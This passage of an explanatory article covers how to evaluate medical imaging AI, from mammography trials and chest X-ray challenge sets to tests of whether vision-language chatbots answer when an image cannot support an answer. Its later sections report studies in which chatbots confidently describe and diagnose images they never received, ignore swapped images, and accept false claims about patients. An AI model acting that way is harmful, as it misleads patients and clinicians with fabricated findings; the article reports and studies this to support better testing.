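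The studies' findings therefore differ less than their headline figures. AI programs located 22% of the cancers that radiologists could not see on a mammogram in the American study and 31% in the Korean one. The share was lower where the group included many tumours that may not have existed at screening. In the review that UCLA Health summarises, estimates of the share of interval cancers that AI could identify ranged from 5% to 78%. The 78% matches the figure that Koch and colleagues reported, which applies only to cancers the program had already given its top score.

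Locating a hidden cancer doesn't guarantee earlier treatment. The tomosynthesis researchers point out in AuntMinnie's *AI reduces false-negative rates on screening DBT* that a radiologist has to agree with the program before calling a woman back. When the program marks an occult cancer, the radiologist sees normal tissue there, as with most false alarms.

### The MASAI trial

All of these studies ran programs on old mammograms, so they can't show what radiologists would have done with the marks. The Swedish MASAI trial can, because its radiologists used a program during screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to one of two kinds of screening, and 105,915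 women were included in the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

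The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. UCLA Health reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44.3%.

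Sensitivity rose clearly while interval cancers hardly changed. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers even if interval cancers stay the same. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11.

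If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. So the extra cancers found at screening account for more than two-thirds of the gain. Most of these cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within the two years of follow-up. Finding them early may have helped the women, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm.

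The trial is good evidence that radiologists working with AI find more of the cancers that mammograms show, without more false alarms. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity at every level of breast density. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, and fewer of the larger ones, 38 against 48. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, since the control group already had two readers and the program took over part of their work. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. AuntMinnie reports that a 2026 study of that arrangement, by Ambinder and colleagues, found no significant benefit from the same company's program.

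MASAI provides much less evidence about occult cancers, which mammography cannot show. Both groups had the same kind of examination, and the outcomes that Gommers and colleagues list do not separate overlooked cancers from occult ones. If 24% of the control group's interval cancers were occult, as in the American study, about 22 women would have had one. A program that led radiologists to a third of such cancers would have prevented about seven interval cancers, far too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

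Reviewers could still classify the trial's roughly 175 interval cancers and compare the two groups. If AI mainly improves reading, the AI group should have fewer reading errors and about as many occult cancers. The review would miss occult tumours that caused no symptoms within two years, and researchers would need another modality, such as MRI, to count those.

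## Building a test set for conditions the modality may not show

Even a trial as large as MASAI probably had only about two dozen occult interval cancers in each group. A hospital can find that many by searching its records, without screening anyone, and then test a program on those patients' earlier images. Such a collection is called a challenge set, a test set of cases chosen because a program may fail on them.

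### Failures hidden inside a diagnosis

A diagnosis such as "hip fracture" covers cases that look very different on an X-ray, and a program may do well on the common ones and badly on the rest. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification when nobody has labelled the separate groups. The paper re-examines a program that had detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures at an Adelaide hospital. A radiologist sorted the fractures by position and appearance and found that the program had detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

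Sorting cases by a list finds only the groups that someone thought to include, so the researchers also looked for what a program's mistakes had in common. When they did this for a network trained to find pneumothorax in a large public collection of chest X-rays, they noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, which revealed the shortcut mentioned earlier. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the patients had a drain, the overall AUC was still a respectable 0.87.

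In a third method, a computer groups the test images by the features that the network has extracted from them. Among the pneumothorax images, 84% of patients in the group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the groups hardly differed in any of the ways the radiologist had found to matter. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason for such failures. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, so grouping by its features may not reveal them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another way to find groups, for hospitals whose records lack the details needed to define them.

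None of these methods can group patients by a disease that left no trace on their X-rays. Grouping them that way requires a diagnosis from a source other than the X-rays.

### A test with 410 X-rays

*The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues in the Toronto area, describes a test that an ordinary hospital has the resources to run. Their test site reads about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. They wanted to check a commercial program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%.

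The researchers took the 250 most recent chest X-rays and added 160 that they picked by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "critical finding", "bullet" and "aneurysm". The program had a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 82.9% on the recent X-rays. It did worse on the picked ones, flagging 21 of 40 with critical findings, 10 of 20 with unusual findings, and 10 of 20 with only one abnormality. Three other programs, which the researchers had trained on public collections, showed a similar drop.

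A radiologist then went through the errors one by one. All four programs missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, which is air in the middle of the chest and can mean the patient needs emergency surgery. The commercial program detects ten conditions. If pneumomediastinum isn't one of them, that miss was a task limit, as were some of the misses among the unusual findings. The 50% figure probably mixes task limits with model errors, and a hospital would have to separate them before complaining to the supplier.

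Building the test set was manageable, since radiologists who flagged suitable X-rays as they came across them could have collected over 80% of it in six months. Sanayei and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of 1% of a site's yearly volume, though they have not checked it at other hospitals.

The labels came from radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, so the test could not count disease that the X-rays did not show. To include those cases, a hospital can keep most of the procedure but must start from a list of diseases instead of X-ray reports.

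### Writing the question and the list

Suppose a hospital is considering a triage program for chest X-rays in its emergency department. The program is intended to detect pneumothorax, pneumonia and lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), and it draws a box around whatever it flags. The hospital first writes down its question: if an adult comes in with chest pain or breathlessness and the program flags nothing, how likely is it that the patient has a disease that would change the treatment?

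*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) begins in much the same way. It describes an audit that either the developer or a hospital can carry out as a structured search for a program's failures. The auditors first compare the official intended use with the hospital's planned use. They then map how the program and the clinic around it could go wrong, gather the data and earlier test results, test the program, and decide what to change.

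For the chest X-ray program, the mapping lists every condition that doctors would not want to miss in these patients. The table shows part of the list for a hypothetical department that sees 10,000 such patients a year.

| Condition | Cases a year | Harm if missed | Shown on a chest X-ray? | In the task? | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pneumothorax | 60 | Can kill within hours | Yes | Yes | Panel of radiologists |
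| Small pneumothorax | 20 | May grow | Sometimes | Yes | CT |
| Pneumonia | 900 | Can kill within days | Sometimes | Yes | CT and course of illness |
| Lung cancer under 2 cm | 30 | Later, less effective treatment | Sometimes | Yes | Tissue sample |
| Clot in a lung artery | 150 | Can kill within hours or days | Hardly ever | No | CT with dye |
| Tear in the aorta | 8 | Often kills within days | Sometimes | No | CT angiography |
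| Heart attack | 350 | Can kill within hours | No | No | ECG and repeated blood tests |

The frequencies in the table are guesses, and a real hospital would take them from its own records. The last three rows add up to about 5% of patients. That is compatible with RSNA's *Researchers Use AI to Triage Patients with Chest Pain* (2023), which reports that fewer than 8% of emergency patients with acute chest pain have a clot in the lung, an aortic tear, or an actual or threatened heart attack.

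The fourth column needs evidence too. A torn aorta often makes the middle of the chest look wider on an X-ray. But *Identifying Acute Aortic Syndrome and Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm from Chest Radiography* (Lin, Wang and Chung, 2024) cites findings that 37.4% of tears in the first part of the aorta cause no widening, and that 12.4% of cases show no abnormality. The tear therefore belongs under "sometimes". Detecting it is also outside the program's task, so the program might not flag even a clearly widened aorta.

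No hospital can test everything on its list equally well. Liu and colleagues rank possible failures by severity, frequency, and how likely staff are to notice them before they cause harm. Auditors of a hip fracture program had earlier scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The combined score ranks the risks but doesn't measure how safe the program is.

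That audit left out the chance of noticing a failure because it was about equally low for most of the risks. For a chest X-ray program, that chance varies widely. If the program misses a large pneumothorax, the radiologist who reads the X-ray later will probably see it, but if the program misses a clot, the X-ray gives the radiologist little evidence of it. Occult diseases should therefore rank higher than their frequency alone would suggest.

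### Collecting cases and controls

To find patients with occult disease, the hospital searches its CT reports, laboratory results and final diagnoses, then retrieves the first chest X-ray from the same visit. Most of the confirmation comes from the usual tests for chest pain. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* lists these as an ECG, repeated blood tests for heart damage, and scans such as CT angiography.

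Each X-ray must have been taken before treatment, because a visible chest drain would reveal the diagnosis. The hospital should include every confirmed case from a fixed period, since doctors remember striking cases better than ordinary ones. Nobody should look at the program's output until the set is complete, because testers could otherwise make its measured sensitivity as low as they wanted by adding cases it had missed.

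Collecting enough cases of a rare disease for a test set can take years. A department that sees 8 aortic tears a year would need almost four years to collect 30. Lin and colleagues needed ten years of records from three Taiwanese hospitals to find 382 patients with acute aortic disease or a large aneurysm. A smaller hospital would have to pool cases with other hospitals.

Two radiologists then read the X-rays without knowing the diagnoses and record whether they can see the disease. This separates likely model errors from likely modality limits. For example, of 100 patients with pneumonia on CT, they might see it on the X-rays of 80. If the program misses 15 of those 80, the supplier has something to fix. The hospital must use other means to find cases like the 20 the radiologists could not see.

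The controls should be patients who came to the same department with the same symptoms during the same months but had none of the listed diseases. Few patients have every test, so the hospital may have to rely on records from the following 30 days to confirm that nothing was missed.

Healthy volunteers would be easier to find but would make the program look more accurate than it is. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* describes a test of four commercial programs on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients. For airspace disease (cloudy areas in the lung, as in pneumonia), specificity was 85% to 96% on X-rays with no more than one finding, but 27% to 69% on those with four or more.

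Cases and controls should also come from the same scanners, because the scanner can affect how often a program makes errors. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a lung nodule program that produced between 1.3 and 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the scanner's manufacturer.

The way staff take the X-ray can also make the results misleading. The four commercial programs generally had lower specificity on X-rays taken from front to back, which staff often do at the bedside when a patient is too ill to stand. Suppose the imaginary program flags 30% of heart attack patients and 10% of controls. If most of the heart attack patients had bedside X-rays, and the program flags 30% of bedside X-rays whether or not the patient had a heart attack, it has detected only that these patients were very ill.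 The hospital can check this by comparing heart attack patients who had bedside X-rays with controls who also had them.

### What small groups can show

Suppose the program flags 18 of 20 small pneumothoraces. Its sensitivity on these cases is 90%, but another 20 patients might give a different result. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit the count reasonably well. It contains every true rate p for which

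|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of cases. For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. At a true rate of 70%, the right-hand side is 20.1 percentage points and the observed 90% is 20 points away, so 70% only just qualifies. A simpler textbook formula puts the observed rate in place of p on the right, and would give an upper end of 103% here, which is impossible. With 180 out of 200, the Wilson interval narrows to 85% to 93%.

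A perfect score on a small test set does not rule out a substantial miss rate. If a program misses 10% of cases, the chance that it catches 30 in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 cases without a miss are still just compatible with a miss rate near 10%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a run with no misses is 3 divided by the number of cases. A hospital that wants to exclude a miss rate above 1% therefore needs about 300 cases with no misses.

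A small group of cases can reveal poor performance much more easily than it can confirm good performance. In a study by Sanayei and colleagues, a program flagged 10 of 20 unusual findings, which means its true rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Even 70% is far below the 95.9% the developer had reported, so 20 X-rays were enough to show a problem.

Without separate results for each group, a high overall figure can hide almost anything. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a group can have:

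lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

If a program has an overall sensitivity of 84% and women make up 47% of the patients, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. In a group that makes up 14% of patients, the program could miss every case and still report 85% overall. (Strictly, the share should be the group's share of the people with the disease.)

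Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology programs. Only 77 divided patients by sex, age or ethnicity and reported both the size of each group and the program's results for it. A hospital that wants to compare two groups also needs more cases than most studies have. Walston and colleagues estimate that comparing a program's sensitivity in men and women requires 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis, if the two sensitivities are 85% and 95%. They call the method a Wilson equation in their supplement, but it is the standard sample-size formula for distinguishing two rates.

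### Setting the pass conditions

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the program, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Before testing, Sanayei and colleagues set minimum sensitivities of 85% for recent X-rays, 80% for critical findings and 70% for unusual ones.

The next table does the same for the imaginary program. To pass, the program must have the lower end of the Wilson interval at or above the limit for the diseases in its task, and the upper end at or below the limit for the controls. These limits are examples, and another hospital could reasonably choose others.

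| Group | Number | Limit | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pneumothorax, no drain | 60 | 85% | At least 57 flagged |
| Small pneumothorax, no drain | 40 | 60% | At least 31 flagged |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 70% | At least 79 flagged |
| Lung cancer under 2 cm | 50 | 40% | At least 27 marked in the right place |
| Clot in a lung artery | 100 | None | Any flag rate, if the supplier makes no claim about clots |
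| Tear in the aorta | 30 | None | Any flag rate, if the supplier makes no claim about tears |
| Heart attack | 50 | None | About the same flag rate as the controls |
| Controls | 300 | 15% | No more than 32 flagged |

The limit is strictest for a large pneumothorax, which is easy to see on an X-ray and can kill quickly. Many products would fail even the 60% limit for small ones. Among the four commercial programs, sensitivity ranged from 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and small collections of fluid, and from 81% to 100% for larger findings.

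The pneumonia limit allows for cases that show only on CT. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* reports a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66.0% for a commercial program on 948 breathless emergency patients. Two radiologists determined who had pneumonia by reading the same X-rays, so the program would probably do less well if CT were used to decide who had pneumonia. A specificity of 66% would also be far too low to meet the condition for the controls.

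For small cancers, the mark must be in the right place, as in the stricter breast screening studies. A 40% limit is tolerable only because a radiologist still reads every X-ray and because a few days' delay matters less for a cancer than for a collapsed lung.

For clots and aortic tears, no flag rate that an X-ray program is likely to reach would justify skipping the usual tests. The hospital must still report that rate next to the rate for controls. Suppose the program flags 18 of 100 patients with clots and 30 of 300 controls, a difference of 8 percentage points with a plausible range from just under 1 to about 17. If the program's boxes lie around fluid at the base of the lung, it is probably detecting a side effect of some clots, but if they are scattered at random, the hospital should suspect a difference in how it chose the two groups. In either case, the program missed 82 patients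 with a clot, so a supplier's claim that an unflagged X-ray makes a clot unlikely would fail.

Some good programs also fail strict limits. A program that truly detects 95% of large pneumothoraces has about a one in three chance of missing more than 3 of the 60. Testing on more cases would make this less likely. According to calculations by Sanayei and colleagues, which use a slightly looser standard, a test needs 68 cases to give such a program an 80% chance of clearing a limit of 85%.

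A model can pass every row and still fail on a condition missing from the list, so Liu and colleagues advise auditors to look through the individual errors as well. In the hip fracture audit, they noticed that many errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease. They then labelled all such cases in the data and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Auditors need to confirm a result found this way on new cases, because anyone who checks enough groups will find one with a bad result by chance.

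### Correcting for the hard cases

A challenge set has a far higher proportion of ill people and difficult cases than an emergency department does. The rate for each group is still meaningful, but an overall figure depends on how many cases of each kind the testers included.

Suppose the program flags 57 of the 60 large pneumothoraces and 24 of the 40 small ones. It fails the condition for small ones. Its raw sensitivity for pneumothorax is 81 out of 100, or 81%. In the invented department, though, three-quarters of pneumothoraces are large. Weighting each group by its real share gives

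0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 60% = 86%

This is the figure to expect in daily use. The program still fails, because the hospital set a separate requirement for small pneumothoraces so that good results on large ones could not make up for poor results on small ones.

The distortion is much greater for the share of flags that are correct. Lin and colleagues tested their networks on 76 patients with aortic disease and 76 without it. The rates they report for the network with the best overall score imply that it flagged about 52 of the patients with disease and 9 of those without it, so 85% of its flags were correct. If the same rates held for aortic tears in the invented department, the network would flag 5 or 6 of the 8 tears a year and about 1,180 people without one, so fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be correct.

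Residual risk changes in the opposite direction. In the balanced test set, about a quarter of the unflagged people had aortic disease. In the department, the risk of a tear would be about 1 in 3,500 after an unflagged X-ray, compared with 1 in 1,250 before it. The risk would be this low mainly because tears are rare to begin with.

The hospital needs to know how common each group is among its patients to do these calculations, which is a good reason to include some consecutive patients, as Sanayei and colleagues did with their 250 recent X-rays. Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance when a group has few cases. If a test set has only 5 cases from a group that makes up a third of real patients, one lucky detection raises the overall figure by almost 7 percentage points.

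Reweighting can't make up for patients missing from the test set. Lin and colleagues excluded people with aortic disease if their X-rays also showed pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or a tumour, and sensitivity may be lower in such patients. The paper does not list the same exclusions for the controls. If some controls had these abnormalities, the network could have used clear lungs as a sign of aortic disease, although the researchers reduced this risk by cropping the images to the heart and aorta. The cases were also about four years older on average than the controls and more often had high blood pressure. A network may partly recognise age from an X-ray, so matching the controls by age would have made the result easier to interpret.

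### Testing where failure seems certain

One could object that half of this work is pointless. A chest X-ray does not show a heart attack, so the program will miss it, and the hospital could say so without collecting 50 cases.

The objection is nearly right for heart attacks. If the program's false alarm rate is 10%, we can predict that it will flag about 35 of the department's 350 heart attacks a year and miss the other 315. A small group of cases is enough to check this prediction, and there is little reason to repeat the check after every software update.

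For other diseases, a model is less certain to fail than it seems. Radiologists long considered pancreatic cancer undetectable on plain CT, until PANDA detected most cases. Researchers now make similar claims for the chest X-ray. RSNA describes a neural network from Massachusetts General Hospital that uses a chest X-ray to predict whether, within 30 days, a patient with chest pain will die of any cause or have a heart attack, a threatened heart attack, a lung clot or an aortic tear. The researchers set the threshold to catch 99% of patients who had one of these outcomes. At that threshold, age, sex and blood tests alone would have spared 2% of patients further tests, and adding the X-ray raised this to 14%.

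The network may have achieved that result without detecting clots, because it predicts several outcomes together, including deaths from other causes, and an X-ray can show that someone is old or has a weak heart. A hospital could learn more by testing the network separately on its 100 clot cases, 30 tear cases and 50 heart attack cases, comparing each group with controls of similar age.

*Detection of acute thoracic aortic dissection based on plain chest radiography* proposes an X-ray program as a screening test for aortic tears in emergency patients. Published sensitivities on X-ray range from about 68% for the network of Lin and colleagues to 94% in another study they cite. The task is much easier on CT angiography, where *Automated Detection and Differentiation of Stanford Type A and Type B* reports an accuracy of 98.1%. A hospital that has already collected 30 cases of aortic tears, with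 the X-ray and CT for each, can check a supplier's claim in an afternoon.

Unexpected success may also come from a shortcut. If a program flags many more heart attack patients than controls, it may be recognizing bedside X-rays rather than heart attacks. If so, it will raise more false alarms wherever staff take many bedside X-rays, such as in intensive care. Diseases that the image should not show are useful for detecting shortcuts because the image contains little real signal that could explain the program's success.

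Finally, a program can make things worse for patients whose condition it cannot detect. Heart attack patients may have cleaner lungs than the other people in the waiting room, many of whom have old scars or chronic lung disease. If the program flagged 4% of the heart attack patients and 10% of the controls, the heart attack patients' X-rays would on average wait longer in the queue than before the hospital bought the program. Knowing that an X-ray does not show a heart attack is not enough to predict this delay.

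## Testing whether image-reading chatbots know when an image cannot answer

A program built to find collapsed lungs reports only on collapsed lungs. General chatbots such as GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are not limited to a fixed list of conditions. They are vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text and reply in text, so a doctor or patient can upload any picture and ask anything about it. The chatbot will often reply even if the picture does not show enough to answer the question.

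Suppose a footballer twists her knee and feels a pop. She uploads a plain X-ray to a chatbot and asks whether she has torn her anterior cruciate ligament, one of the bands that hold the joint together. Ligaments absorb X-rays about as much as the muscle and fluid around them, so the image shows her bones but not whether the ligament is torn. The chatbot may reply that it sees no sign of a tear, which is true of the image, but she will probably take it to mean that her ligament is intact.

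A good reply would say that a plain X-ray does not show this ligament and that an MRI scan, which does, would settle whether it is torn. It could add that a small flake of bone pulled off the edge of the shin bone often accompanies a torn cruciate ligament, so a flake on the X-ray would make a tear more likely, but its absence would not rule one out.

The chatbot can also take its answer from her words. A twist and a pop suggest a torn ligament to anyone who has read about knees, with or without the X-ray. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training encourages this. In training, the computer calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the correct answer. For the best model that ignores the image and the best one that uses it,

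average loss without the image − average loss with it = information the image adds once the question is known

If 99 out of 100 questions of a certain kind have the answer "yes", the image can add at most 0.08 bits of information per question, compared with up to 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally common. When answers are this lopsided, training does little to make the model use the image. People also tend to ask about an image because it shows something, so a model that guesses what a missing image shows from the question will tend towards noteworthy findings.

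### Four tests

Testers can separate these faults by keeping the footballer's question the same and changing what comes with it.

| What the model receives | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A plain X-ray of her knee | An X-ray cannot show this; an MRI can | The model does not relate the question to what the modality records |
| No image | There is no image | The model answers from the words |
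| A chest X-ray, or a photograph of skin | This is not a knee scan | The model does not check what the image is |
| The knee X-ray and an MRI of the same knee | Torn or intact, as the MRI shows | The model declines by habit or cannot read the MRI |

A model that declines every question passes the first three tests and fails the last. A model that always says "torn" can pass the last test if every patient has a tear, so the testers also need patients with intact ligaments. They should ask about something the X-ray can show, such as whether the kneecap is broken, to check that the model does not refuse all questions about plain X-rays.

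Tests need separate rates for two kinds of error: answering when the answer is absent and declining when it is present. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 language models on written reports, some of which did not contain the answer to the question. Models with similar overall scores differed more than twofold in how often they gave a false answer. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the instructions made 12 of the 13 models decline more often, but three-quarters of the answers they withdrew had largely matched the correct text. Telling a chatbot to be more careful may therefore suppress more good answers than bad ones.

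### Answers without an image

Researchers have studied the second test most. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to general knowledge, and sent them to chatbots without the images. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. A patient whose upload fails could therefore get a description of a scan that the chatbot never received.

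The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. It sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often overall. Its frequent diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gives an example in which the question was "What is the diagnosis?", with no image. The choices were four bowel diseases or infections and "unknown". GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Gemini Pro all chose pneumatosis cystoides coli, a rare condition with gas pockets in the bowel wall. GPT-4o declined, but on the false grounds that it could not view images. One example is not enough to estimate an error rate, but four models choosing the same rare disease suggests that they recognised the question or had learned that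 rare diseases are often the right answer in medical quizzes.

Models can score well on standard tests with such guesses. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used sets of questions about images and videos, three of them medical. Without the images and videos, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them.

Part of the accuracy a model keeps without the image comes from lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with the image and 45% without it has kept 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 25%. Counting only the points above that level, the model has kept 20 of 35, or 57%. The ratio of the two raw scores therefore overstates how much of the accuracy comes from the text, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

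Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result with a small language model that cannot take images, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA questions held back from training, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did too well to have been guessing at random, so it must have been able to infer many of the answers from the questions alone. A hospital that chose a chatbot by its score on this test could end up with one that does not use X-rays.

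The share of questions that models can answer without the image varies widely by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* covers ten subject areas and finds that, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. No single model can have exceeded that share. Including the image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one area and by 77 in another.

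GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they let it behave as if the image were there. A test designer who removed only the questions that a model guesses correctly would therefore leave in others that it can answer without the picture.

### Testing whether the X-ray changes the answer

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined eight systems that anyone can download. Five take an X-ray and a question, two take only the question, and one takes only the X-ray. The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a certain finding was present.

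The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that did receive the X-rays. On a group of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, compared with about 87% for the best general system, Gemma-4-26B. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on this group, so a high score can reflect little more than the mix of cases, as in the earlier example of a program that never flagged anyone.

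When the researchers removed the X-rays, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of them, MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1% and Mistral-Small-4-119B to 1.6%, and most of their other replies were "no".

The models were asked different questions, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the heart attacks and melanomas that Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed from missing pictures. Gemini had to describe an image and name a diagnosis, while the other models only had to say whether a particular finding was present. Asking for a diagnosis makes a false alarm more likely, while a yes-or-no question lets a model give false reassurance by answering "no." Someone worried about a collapsed lung couldn't tell whether that answer came from a clear X-ray or a failed upload.

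An image can also lack the part needed for a diagnosis. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covers up the main skin lesion in 200 photographs and asks MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model still gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When instructed to describe the lesion before deciding, it declined in 72% of cases, up from 12%, but still diagnosed the hidden lesion in the rest.

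*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes testing a model under five conditions: the real image, a blank one, the same pixels in random order, no image, and a different but similar image chosen by computer. The last is the hardest to notice because nothing about the picture looks wrong. If a model's accuracy barely changes across the five conditions, most of that accuracy comes from the text.

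Lotfinia and colleagues made a similar swap, replacing an X-ray that showed a finding with another patient's X-ray that did not, or the reverse, so a correct answer should have changed. After the swap, Gemma-4-26B repeated 46% of its originally correct answers and Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 52%.

A model can look at the new X-ray and misread it, so keeping the same answer half the time does not mean that these models ignored the image that often. The system that received only X-rays, and so could not have answered from the question, still kept about 40% of its answers. A better check compares this swap with one for an X-ray that has the same finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers after the original swap and 22% when the finding stayed the same, so the X-ray did influence it. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14%, so its answers hardly depended on whether the finding was there.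 LLaVA-Med-7B, a model trained for medicine, answered "yes" whatever it received.

Three radiologists also took part. The two who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

### Images of the wrong kind

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It answered "no" to the other 253. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B also answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. That answer is technically correct, since a photograph of a cat shows no pneumonia, but a useful assistant would point out that the image is not a chest X-ray.

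*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) covers more kinds of image. Its 1,000 questions are divided about equally among CT, MRI, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and tissue slides. They include 250 each of four types: ordinary questions, questions paired with an image from an unrelated modality, questions with a hidden false assumption, and questions that openly assert something false about the patient.

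| Model | Ordinary question | Wrong kind of image | Hidden false assumption | Open false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8% | 97.6% | 74.8% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

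(The other four models were two older versions of LLaVA and two of Qwen2-VL, and none scored above 43.9% overall.)

The best models almost always noticed an unrelated image, but they answered only about two-thirds of ordinary questions correctly. Recognising that a picture is a heart tracing rather than a brain scan is evidently much easier than interpreting it. It is also easier than noticing, in the footballer's case, that the picture shows the correct knee but not the ligament. A score of 99% on mismatched images is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on the first test.

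The models did even worse on the open false claims, where the best score was 38%, so many of them might well have agreed if the footballer had written that her X-ray showed a torn ligament. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the comparison, dates from 2024, and newer ones may reject such claims more often.

### Radiology's Last Exam and the option not to answer

Even with the right image, a chatbot should sometimes respond that it cannot make the diagnosis. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests this with Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE).

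The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) appeared in September 2025. It contained 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each requiring one diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
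| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The instructions required the models to give only the diagnosis, without any statement of uncertainty. The test therefore measured accuracy and could not show whether a model would have declined to answer if allowed to.

Accuracy improved quickly. In November, the lab gave the same 50 cases to a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% through its programming interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025).

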